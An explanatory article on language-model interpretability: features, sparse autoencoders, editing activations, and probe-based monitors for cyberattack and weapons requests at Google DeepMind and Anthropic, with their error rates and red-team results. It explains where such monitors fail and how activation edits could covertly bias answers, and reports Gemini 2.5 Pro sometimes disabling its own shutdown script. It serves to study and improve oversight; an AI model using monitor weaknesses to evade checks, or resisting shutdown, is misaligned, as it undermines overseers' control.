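# Using a language model's internal features to monitor, steer and remove knowledge, and how that access can be misused

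## What a feature is, and what it means to have access to one

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text one small piece at a time. To make each prediction, it computes with long lists of numbers. Researchers in a field called interpretability have found patterns in these lists that correspond to concepts a person can name, such as the French language or a wrong answer to a puzzle. They call such a pattern a feature. People who can see a model's features can watch for signs of dangerous behaviour while the model runs, and those who can change them can alter what the model writes, suppress its knowledge of a subject, or bias its analysis of a question. AI companies have begun to use these techniques for safety, but someone could also use them to influence a model's answers without telling the people who read them.

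### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are short strings of text from a fixed vocabulary, often whole words or pieces of words. For example, the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 48 layers, a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, and a list of 4,096 numbers for each token it processes.

The model starts by looking up such a list for every token of the input. The lists then go through the 48 layers in order. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on each token by itself. Neither step replaces the list. Each computes 4,096 new numbers and adds them to the old ones:

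stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer, for one token, is an activation. Researchers also record activations from the two steps before the addition, but they usually use the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token to add to its answer, and repeats the process for the next token.

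Because each layer adds its output to the stream, whatever layer 10 adds is still there at layer 40 unless a layer in between cancels it. Someone who reads the stream at a late layer can therefore see what early layers computed. If that person adds an extra list of numbers at layer 10, every later layer will process it as though the model had computed it.

A model of this size produces 48 activations for each token, nearly 200,000 numbers in all, and nearly 200 million numbers for a thousand-token prompt. Whoever runs the model can save the activations with a few lines of code, but working out what they mean is hard.

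### Concepts as directions

Three numbers define an arrow from the origin to a point in ordinary space. A list of 4,096 numbers also defines an arrow, in a space nobody can picture but where the arithmetic is the same. The dot product measures how far an activation extends in some direction. It multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adds up the products. Nearly every technique for reading a model's features uses it.

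*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) traces the idea that concepts are directions to Word2Vec and GloVe, early systems that gave each word its own list of numbers. In those systems, subtracting the list for "woman" from the list for "man" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so the direction from female to male was about the same for both pairs.

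The linear representation hypothesis carries this over to whole language models. In the version that *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives, the activation for an input x is

f(x) = A z(x)

where the columns of A are M directions, one for each feature, and z(x) is a list of M amounts, none of them negative and at most K of them above zero. Put in words, an activation is a sum of a few concept directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. M may run to millions while K stays small.

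There is a decent reason to expect models to store concepts as directions. Each step of a layer begins by multiplying the stream by a matrix, which amounts to taking many dot products at once. The next layer can therefore read a concept that lies along a direction in a single operation, whereas a concept stored in a more complicated form would have to be decoded first. This doesn't prove that every concept is a direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, mentions a model whose running count of characters traces a curve through the space. A single direction cannot capture a curve, though several together can approximate one.

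### More concepts than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. A model that can discuss tax law, Finnish grammar and the plots of old films presumably needs to represent many more concepts than that. It can do so if the directions are only nearly at right angles, an arrangement researchers call superposition.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, in which two features share one number. The first feature adds 1 to the number when present, and the second subtracts 1. Taking a positive value to mean the first feature and a negative value to mean the second gives the right answer whenever at most one is present. When both are present, the sum is zero and this method misses both. If each feature appears independently in one text out of a hundred, both appear together in only one text in ten thousand, and the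 method still recovers about 99% of the variation in each feature. The cut-off at zero is essential, because a purely linear method, which can only scale and shift the number, never recovers more than half of the variation, however rare the features are.

The same trick fits three features into a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is active, the other two directions give negative readings, so setting negative readings to zero recovers all three values exactly. When all three are equally active, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as when none is active.

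So a model can store a great many concepts in superposition, provided that only a few are active at once. Directions also overlap much less in a large space than in these small examples. Two directions chosen at random in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64, where 1 would mean that they coincide. Among a million random directions, even the pair that overlaps most would have a dot product of only about 0.11. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, under reasonable assumptions about sparsity, a single layer can hold a number of features exponential in its number of neurons, in a form that later layers can easily read. The number of features that can be active together is more tightly limited. For a single linear map to read them all reliably, the number of dimensions in the activation has to grow nearly with the square of the number active,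 but only with the logarithm of the number stored.

This arrangement causes interference. Measuring a concept along its direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

### Four ways of finding a feature

The simplest candidate for a feature is a single neuron, which is one unit of the network and so one number in a list. Researchers can read it without training anything, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Superposition is one cause, but Shi and colleagues show that there can be others. If a model stores two concepts at right angles, so they don't overlap, but turned 45 degrees from the axes that two neurons define, both neurons will respond to both concepts. Researchers who read the neurons one by one would wrongly conclude that the model had mixed the concepts up, because they were measuring along the wrong axes.

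Some neurons respond to a single feature. The survey describes 2023 experiments in which Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons that detect French text in the Pythia family of models. Switching off one of these neurons raised prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A neuron can therefore detect French well and still account for very little of how a larger model processes French.

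Another method starts from examples. A researcher collects texts that involve the concept and texts that do not, averages the activations on each set at some layer, and subtracts the second average from the first. If texts about bridges average (1.8, 1.1, 0) in a model with three-number activations, and other texts average (1.2, 0.3, 0), the bridge direction is the difference, (0.6, 0.8, 0). The method takes little compute and often works well. However, the direction also reflects whatever else separates the two sets, and the method can't detect a property that doesn't change the averages.

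Makelov and colleagues took the method furthest in the work that Shi and colleagues review. They built an entire dictionary of such differences for one small task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The task is to work out which of the people mentioned in a sentence is the indirect object. In strict tests, rebuilding the activations from the dictionary's entries preserved the model's behaviour on the task, removing those entries destroyed it, and swapping two entries had the effect of changing the sentence. But earlier researchers had already worked out which properties mattered for that task, and nobody has a list of such properties for most of what a model does.

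A probe is trained on the same labelled texts. Training searches for a direction w and an offset b such that w · x + b is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. Unlike subtracting averages, training can give less weight to numbers that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information, but does not show that the model uses it, since probes can read many properties of the input even from networks with random, untrained weights. A probe can serve as a monitor once it has a threshold and a response for when the score exceeds it.

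With all of these methods, a person must decide in advance which concept to look for, or at least recognise it in a neuron's behaviour. The last method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), learns its directions from unlabelled text, and they are named afterwards.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a small network that takes an activation, rewrites it as a list of feature values that are mostly zero, and tries to rebuild the activation from that list. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, write out the standard form. With simpler letters for the matrices, it is:

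encoder: f(x) = ReLU(Ex + b)

decoder: x̂ = D f(x) + c

loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The activation is x. Each row of E is the direction along which the encoder measures one feature, and b holds one offset, or bias, for each feature. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of D is the direction that a feature contributes when it is active, c is a constant, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its size, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training adjusts E, D, b and c over a very large number of activations to keep the total loss low, which pushes the SAE towards rebuilding each activation accurately from only a few features.

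A toy example shows the arithmetic. Take an activation of three numbers, x = (2, 1, 0), and a dictionary with a single feature. Its encoder direction and its decoder direction are both (0.6, 0.8, 0), its bias is −0.5, and c is zero. The encoder computes

0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 0 − 0.5 = 1.5

and since this is positive, ReLU leaves it alone. The feature reads 1.5. The decoder multiplies that value by the feature's direction and gets (0.9, 1.2, 0), which is the feature's contribution to the activation. On a different activation, say (0.5, 0, 0), the encoder would get 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the feature would read zero.

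The rebuilt activation (0.9, 1.2, 0) differs from the original by an error of (1.1, −0.2, 0). Part of the error, (0.8, −0.6, 0), is at right angles to the feature, in a direction this dictionary has no entry for. The rest, (0.3, 0.4, 0), lies along the feature, because the activation extends 2.0 in that direction and the bias subtracted 0.5. Real SAEs make both kinds of error. The penalty on active features encourages the second kind, because the SAE can always reduce the penalty a little by giving a feature a lower value than its true strength.

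Several newer designs try to fix this. He and colleagues use one called JumpReLU, which gives each feature a threshold and passes through the full value of any feature above it. Training penalizes the number of active features instead of their size. With no bias and a threshold of 0.5, the toy feature would have a value of 2.0. Another design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero.

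Real dictionaries are much larger. He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features for the smallest of the three models they studied, which has 1.7 billion parameters, with a target of 80 or 160 active features per token on average. Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million features for its Claude 3 Sonnet model, of which about 12 million ever became active. Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so it doesn't measure how many concepts a model has. Shi and colleagues therefore avoid calling dictionary entries "features", since researchers still have to find out whether an entry matches anything in the model.

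### What the reconstruction leaves out

An activation x is the sum of its reconstruction x̂ and an error e, and e is rarely small. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could be missing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that the unexplained share in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, ranged from 6% at the first layer to 53% at layer 22 on the paper's test prompts.

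Bigger dictionaries help less than one might hope. Engels and colleagues, in results that Shi and colleagues report, fitted a curve to the SAEs for one layer of the larger Gemma 2 9B, with n standing for the size of the dictionary:

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

By that formula, 16,000 features leave about 31% unexplained, a million leave about 22%, and no dictionary, however large, would get below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes anyone tested, and a different method might achieve a lower one. The unexplained part contains structure that the SAE's features miss, because a linear formula applied to the same activation can partly predict the error, with an R² (the share of variation predicted) between 0.15 and 0.72 depending on the dictionary.

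A direction's variance is also a poor guide to how much it affects the model's output. At one site Braun and colleagues examined, an ordinary SAE used 593 features for a single high-variance direction, yet disturbing that direction after the first token barely changed the output. In other experiments, removing the error from the residual stream severely damaged the model's performance. For this reason, people who edit features usually compute the error e once, edit the chosen features, and pass the next layer the new reconstruction plus the original error. If they change nothing, the next layer in the toy model receives (0.9, 1.2, 0) + (1.1, −0.2, 0) = (2, 1, 0), exactly as before.

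Labels are a separate weakness. To name a feature, a person or another language model looks at the texts on which it is most active and writes a description. A common test then asks how well the description predicts when the feature will be active. Korznikov and colleagues froze the dictionary directions, or the encoder, at random starting values, trained the rest of the SAE, and scored 0.87 on this test, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a feature's direction is one the model itself uses. (On a harder test, which required control of the model's behaviour by editing a few features, a dictionary with frozen random directions did much worse than trained ones.)

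A general feature such as "this word begins with S" may also fail to activate on certain words that begin with S because a narrower feature activates instead. Researchers call this absorption. It means that with an ordinary SAE, a concept can be present even when its feature is inactive. A design called the Matryoshka SAE, which trains the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself, cut the absorption score on such first-letter features from 0.49 to 0.05.

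The volume of readings is also a problem. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) points out that an SAE works on one token at a time, so even a short transcript yields thousands to millions of feature values, many of which concern syntax or word choice and have no bearing on safety. As an experiment, Anthropic's researchers averaged the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one exchange they tested, a model had wrongly named 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest token-level features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-level feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Another model, acting as judge, preferred the turn-level features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But they were worse at telling one turn from another, at 74% against 95% for the token-level features, because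 averaging had lost the particular words.

### Reading, writing, and who can do either

Read access is the ability to see a model's activations, and write access is the ability to change them while it runs. In the toy example, a person with read access can see that the feature's value is 1.5, and the next layer still receives (2, 1, 0). A person with write access can subtract the feature's contribution, so that the next layer receives (1.1, −0.2, 0) instead. Other edits force the feature to a chosen value (clamping) or add a fixed direction to the activation (a steering vector).

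After the subtraction, the SAE computes the feature's value at (1.1, −0.2, 0) as 0.66 − 0.16 − 0.5 = 0, where the last 0.5 is the SAE's bias. But the new activation still extends 0.5 in the feature's direction, which a later layer without that bias could still use, so the subtraction has not entirely removed the feature from the model.

Changing a feature is also useful for research. Reading a feature can show that information about a concept is present, but to find out whether the model relies on that information, a researcher has to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected from the feature's label. Someone who can only read features has to assume much of their meaning without testing it.

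Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and has the hardware to run the model gets both kinds of access, because the whole computation runs on their own machine. They often do not need to train an SAE either. Google's Gemma Scope offers more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and He and colleagues list similar collections for the Llama and Qwen families and are adding their own. A few developers publish more than weights. Ai2, a research institute, also publishes material from its later stages of training. In September 2026 it described how the interpretability company Goodfire used that material, without needing anyone's permission, to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples.

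The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and therefore both kinds of access, to itself. In principle, it can use that access on every customer request. A company that runs an open-weight model as a service can do the same. Its customers could download the model and inspect their own copy, but that wouldn't show them what happens inside the copy that answers them.

Outside researchers can examine the internals of a closed model only by arrangement with its developer, and such arrangements are new. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations that are to study its models and safeguards from within the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the passage on Goodfire, which is to "embed interpretability researchers and use the Goodfire platform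 to analyze model internals". The work is meant to monitor and debug training runs and to help with alignment, which means making models behave as intended. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of them.

This is at least read access, though the passage does not mention changing activations. OpenAI does say that assessors may receive checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at some point in its training, when an evaluation needs them. A researcher who can run a checkpoint with their own code can usually write to it too, but editing a test copy does not change the answers customers get. Write access matters most for misuse when it is to the copy that serves customers, because an edit there can change all of their answers.

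The independence of the arrangement is also open to question. Mowshowitz welcomed the extra work on interpretability but thought that Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could see the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. For now, the developer of a closed model decides how much of it outside researchers can see.

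Ordinary users of a chat service normally have neither kind of access. They send and receive text, and have no direct way to check whether someone has changed an activation in between.

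## Detecting dangerous behaviour with probes and features

Running a model already computes its activations, so a monitor that reads them adds very little computation. The usual alternative is a second language model that judges each exchange. Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that this can double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion operations for a separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters.

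Kramár and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, which now runs probes of this kind on Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues built their probes at Anthropic to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. Together, the papers cover most of what goes into a working monitor, as well as how often it is wrong.

### Training a probe

The developer first chooses a behaviour to detect. Gemini's developer chose requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to detect because a request to secure a system can look much like a request to break into one. Claude's developer chose requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

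The next step is to collect labelled examples. Security experts selected and labelled the attack requests for the Gemini probes. The harmless examples included ordinary chat and coding prompts, with personal details removed, and "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that resemble attacks. A typical one is a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. Without hard negatives, a probe could score well just by detecting that a prompt is about security.

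The developer then runs the model on every example and records the activation of each token. Kramár and colleagues used a single layer from the middle of the model. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from all layers into one list, and found that the probe performed worse with fewer layers.

The probe itself is usually a logistic classifier:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

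Here x is the activation, w is the probe's direction and b its offset. The function σ squeezes the score w · x + b, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to make this loss small over all the examples, with y = 1 for a dangerous example and y = 0 for a harmless one:

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The loss is small when the probe assigns a probability near 1 to a dangerous example or near 0 to a harmless one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches the wrong extreme.

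Suppose training has reached w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and b = −1, and the next example is harmless and has the activation (2, 1, 0). The score is 1.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the probe assigns a 73% probability that this harmless example is harmful. With a step size of 0.1, training corrects this by subtracting 0.1 × 0.73 times the activation from w, and 0.1 × 0.73 from b. The direction becomes (0.45, 0.73, 0), the offset becomes −1.07, and the probability for the same activation falls to 0.64. Many thousands of such corrections, over many examples, produce a direction that separates the two sets as well as a single direction can.

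### From token scores to one decision

The formula gives a score for each token, but the operator needs one decision for the whole prompt, which may be a million tokens long. The simplest rule is to average the scores, but this can hide a short dangerous passage. If ten consecutive tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score +5 and the rest score −2, the average is −1.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

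Taking the highest score avoids this, but then one stray token is enough to flag a harmless prompt. If one harmless token in a million scores +5, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance of containing at least one. A compromise is to average over a short sliding window and take the highest average. With a window of ten tokens, the suspicious passage still scores +5, while a single stray +5 among tokens at −2 gives only −1.3. McKenzie and colleagues introduced this rule for probes in 2025, in work on detecting high-stakes interactions. Kramár and colleagues combined it with attention, which uses learned weights to count some tokens in the window more than others.

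This rolling attention probe was trained on short prompts and then tested on material unlike its training data, including coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives the error rates of four monitors on each test set. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the last column, is a language model instructed to read and judge each prompt.

| Test set | Linear probe, average score | Linear probe, peak of a moving average | Rolling attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
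|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts, flagged | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts, flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions, flagged | 11.4% | 16.8% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations, flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks, missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long attacks, missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
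| Attack conversations, missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The averaging probe missed almost every attack in a very long prompt, as expected from the arithmetic above. The moving-average probe caught those attacks but also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. The rolling attention probe did reasonably well on both. Training an ordinary attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well, but took 22 times as much compute.

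Kramár and colleagues describe their best probes as outperforming the language models in some places and as comparable to them in others. Their main results fit the second description. The weighted error over all the test sets was 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.6% for the rolling attention probe and 6.2% for the averaging probe. But the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

Anthropic's probe runs while Claude is still writing its answer, and a single flag cuts the answer off. But its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them goes into dangerous detail. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on the shared paragraph, since that paragraph is labelled "dangerous" in one of the two exchanges.

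Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by weighting the loss at each token in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens. A token where z is +3 then counts about 148 times as much as one where z is −2. A low score on the shared paragraph therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident flag in a harmless exchange adds a great deal. In their tests, the averaging and the weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most.

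### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimizing a weighted average of the two error rates on prompts not used in training. False flags on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50 and missed attacks had a weight of 5, so flagging 1% of ordinary prompts counted as much as missing 10% of attacks.

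Under these weights, wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary prompts is as bad as missing 10% of attacks. Because attacks are rare, this strongly favours catching attacks when one counts prompts, although the percentages suggest a preference for leaving ordinary users alone. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, then among a million prompts, 1% of the ordinary ones is about 10,000 and 10% of the attacks is 10, so one missed attack counts as much as a thousand false flags.

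The harm from a false positive depends on how the operator responds to the flag. The operator may refuse the request, stop an answer halfway, or pass the exchange to a more careful check. A threshold that produces too many false positives for refusing requests can be acceptable for triggering a further check.

### Rare dangers and false flags

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are dangerous, and its monitor catches 90% of the dangerous ones with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor will produce 90 true flags and, from the other 999,900 exchanges, about 1,000 false ones. Only about one flag in twelve is real, so an operator who refused every flagged request would reject about eleven harmless requests for each dangerous one.

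A second check could examine only the flagged exchanges. If it keeps 95% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, about 86 true flags and 20 false ones remain, so about four flags in five are real. It also discards four or five true flags, adding to the ten dangerous exchanges that the first monitor missed. Because the second check examines about 1,100 exchanges instead of a million, it can be slower and use more compute per exchange.

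These proportions depend on how common dangerous exchanges are, which the operator rarely knows. If 10 of the million exchanges were dangerous instead of 100, the same two checks would leave about 9 true flags and 20 false ones.

A second check only helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues scored the same attempted attacks with their probe and two separate language-model classifiers, and found that the probe agreed less closely with the small classifier than the two classifiers agreed with each other. A weighted average of the probe's and the small classifier's scores also stopped more attacks than either score alone. The researchers tuned the weights on the same data they used to measure performance, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did nearly as well.

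Their final system follows this pattern. The probe scores every exchange. When its score passes a low threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, if the probe gives +2 (suspicious) and the classifier gives −3 (not suspicious), the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the classifier's score outweighs the probe's.

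Anthropic ran this system in shadow mode, scoring exchanges without acting on them, on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, or 500 exchanges in a million. The number of correct flags can't be worked out from that rate alone, but if dangerous exchanges were as common as in the example above, at least four fifths of the flags would have been false. The new system still flagged less than a seventh as much traffic as Anthropic's earlier published system had refused (0.38%). It also cost about a fortieth as much to run as a Haiku-sized classifier reading every exchange.

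Anthropic tested the system by having people try to get past it. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, looking for one method that would make the model answer eight dangerous questions in detail. One method worked on more than five of the eight, counting answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No method worked on all eight.

One success in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate of any system in the paper, but it is based on a single event. The same number of attempts would be expected to produce 1.7 successes against the previous two-stage system, which had no probe, and 3.7 against the oldest system. The results are good evidence that the new system, which needs much less computation, is about as strong as its predecessors, but weak evidence that it is stronger.

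DeepMind's two-stage design scores each prompt with a probe and sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash only if the score falls between two thresholds. The probe alone classifies prompts below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as dangerous. Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. Another setting also had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlapped for most of these settings, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

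### Intent or topic?

Such a probe can detect at most the intent that a text expresses, not the user's actual intent, though researchers often describe it as detecting harmful intent. If a hospital's security officer and a criminal type exactly the same prompt, the model computes the same activations, up to small numerical noise, so no probe can tell the two people apart. Tests can settle whether a probe detects expressed intent or merely reacts to a subject or a style of writing.

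The hard negatives in DeepMind's experiments are one such test. A monitor that recognised only the topic of computer security would flag attacks and harmless security questions at about the same rate. The rolling attention probe flagged 91% of short attacks and 7% of harmless security questions, so it responds to much more than the topic. But it flagged the harmless security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts, so the topic still affects its output. Other designs did worse. On conversations of several turns, the linear probe with the moving average flagged 95% of the attacks and 75% of the harmless security discussions, which is close to detecting only the topic. Language models used as monitors can have the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged twice as many harmless security questions as the rolling attention probe.

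Anthropic's probe had a similar weakness. Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and the Haiku classifier to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, and tested both on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe was almost as hard to get past as the classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Such a monitor therefore wrongly flags chemists and biologists more often than its overall false positive rate suggests.

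A more direct test is to keep the harmful words but change what the user asks for. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind trained probes at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They began with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another, 4,046 training examples in all. They modified some harmful requests by adding text meant to get past a model's safeguards. They also placed harmful requests inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in a passage, where the text was still harmful but the correct answer was just a number. The final test used different datasets, different ways of getting past safeguards and different innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

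A linear probe separated harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly. Its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the original kind of data and above 0.999 on the new kind. Vocabulary can't explain this, because alarming words appeared in both harmful and harmless prompts. The result doesn't show that the probe would work as well in deployment. Even with an AUROC of 0.999, about 1,000 in a million harmless exchanges could score higher than a typical dangerous one.

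In an early version of the same project's data, the harmful and harmless sets differed in ways unrelated to harm. Only the harmless set contained questions, and all the harmful examples were instructions, so a probe could have done well by detecting question marks. The sets also differed in formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before running the final experiments, but someone who trained a probe on the two public datasets as they were would have had an excellent score and no reason to suspect a problem.

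Deception detectors are harder to test, because researchers have few examples where they know a model is trying to deceive. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should now lie. It could score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss any deception that a model planned more carefully.

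*GAVEL* (2026) describes a system that breaks behaviour into smaller parts called cognitive elements, detects each one from activations, and applies logical rules to the results, rather than training one probe on a broad label like "dangerous". A hypothetical rule against fraud might require that the model is both posing as a bank and asking for account details, since either alone could be innocent. Users can read, change and share such a rule, which they can't do with the 4,096 numbers in a probe's direction.

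Rules of this kind reduce false flags but miss more real cases. If each of two detectors catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, a rule that requires both will catch 81% of real cases and wrongly flag 0.09% of harmless ones. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since harmless text such as a training course on bank fraud would probably set off both detectors. *GAVEL* reports that its rules achieve better precision than broad misuse detectors. It leaves to future work violations that unfold over a long conversation and attacks on the rules themselves.

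### SAE features as monitors

An SAE contains tens of thousands of directions, each with its own offset, so an operator could pick the feature whose description matches the dangerous behaviour and watch its value. Calculating that value takes nearly the same arithmetic as a probe. An SAE learns its directions without labelled examples, but a person still has to find the right feature, and needs labelled examples to choose a threshold and measure the errors.

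Smith and colleagues had expected SAE features to have an advantage over ordinary probes on unfamiliar prompts. A probe with thousands of free parameters can fit accidental patterns in its training data. A monitor limited to a few features, each with its own meaning, might be forced to rely on the relevant concepts instead. The team tested this idea on the same harmful-intent data.

No single SAE feature fit even the training examples well. Small probes that combined about 20 features fit them, and did nearly as well on fresh examples of the same kind. But these probes lost more accuracy than the ordinary linear probe on the new datasets and disguises. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

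Part of the loss comes from reconstruction error, meaning information that never reached the features. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activation scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar data than one trained on the original. The researchers had several explanations for the rest of the loss but could not tell which was right. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, the SAE may have learned it badly, or the dictionary may have contained accidental patterns as readily as meaningful ones, in which case using only a few features offers no protection against the accidental ones.

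*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with linear probes over a wide range of datasets and found much the same, which is stronger evidence than one experiment on one kind of danger. According to Smith and colleagues, the SAE probes in that study rarely did better, mostly when many of the training labels were wrong or, possibly, when there were very few examples. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising early results repeatedly misled the researchers, then disappeared once they put real effort into the simpler method. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

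Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a partial exception in their work on biological misuse. SAE features had a slight advantage when the researchers took each feature's highest value across the prompt before training the classifier. Kantamneni's group later found that this method does not consistently beat an attention probe, which also combines evidence from many tokens.

SAEs were still useful for checking the data. Smith and colleagues noticed the flaw in their data because of an SAE feature for question marks, and they doubted that they would have caught it with linear probes alone. The comparison was therefore a little unfair to SAEs, since the linear probe benefited from data that SAEs had helped to clean. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that simpler methods can also find such flaws, for example looking at which ordinary texts a linear probe scores highest.

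### DeepMind's change of direction

DeepMind's interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs. After the harmful-intent results and similar disappointments elsewhere with unlearning and steering, it made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, though they did not call them useless.

In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had given up trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, and would instead work on problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. They said each project should have a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that stands in for the real goal. They partly blamed their slow progress on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the lack of such a task. For months they had reduced the error in how SAEs of a given sparsity reconstructed activations, without knowing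 how low it had to be for an SAE to be useful. They learned more from a few experiments on detecting harmful intent than from that work.

The other change was to try the simplest method first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown did, the model always complied, so they did not go on to examine its activations. SAEs are still useful in this approach for discovering things nobody thought to look for. Once researchers know what they want to detect, Nanda and colleagues recommend building a dataset for it, which often leads to a probe.

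Nanda and colleagues concede that basic science might sometimes pay off in ways no proxy task would have predicted, and they report that their team disagrees about how much of it to support. For monitoring, though, the case for the change is strong. Five of the eight people who signed the December statement also worked on the Gemini probes, which appeared a month later. The probes improved through better ways of combining token scores. Moving from an averaging linear probe to the best design cut the weighted error by 3.9 percentage points, while picking the best of 100 training runs typically cut it by 0.3 points.

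### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar shift, from the long-term aim of fully explaining how models work to research that can help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026).

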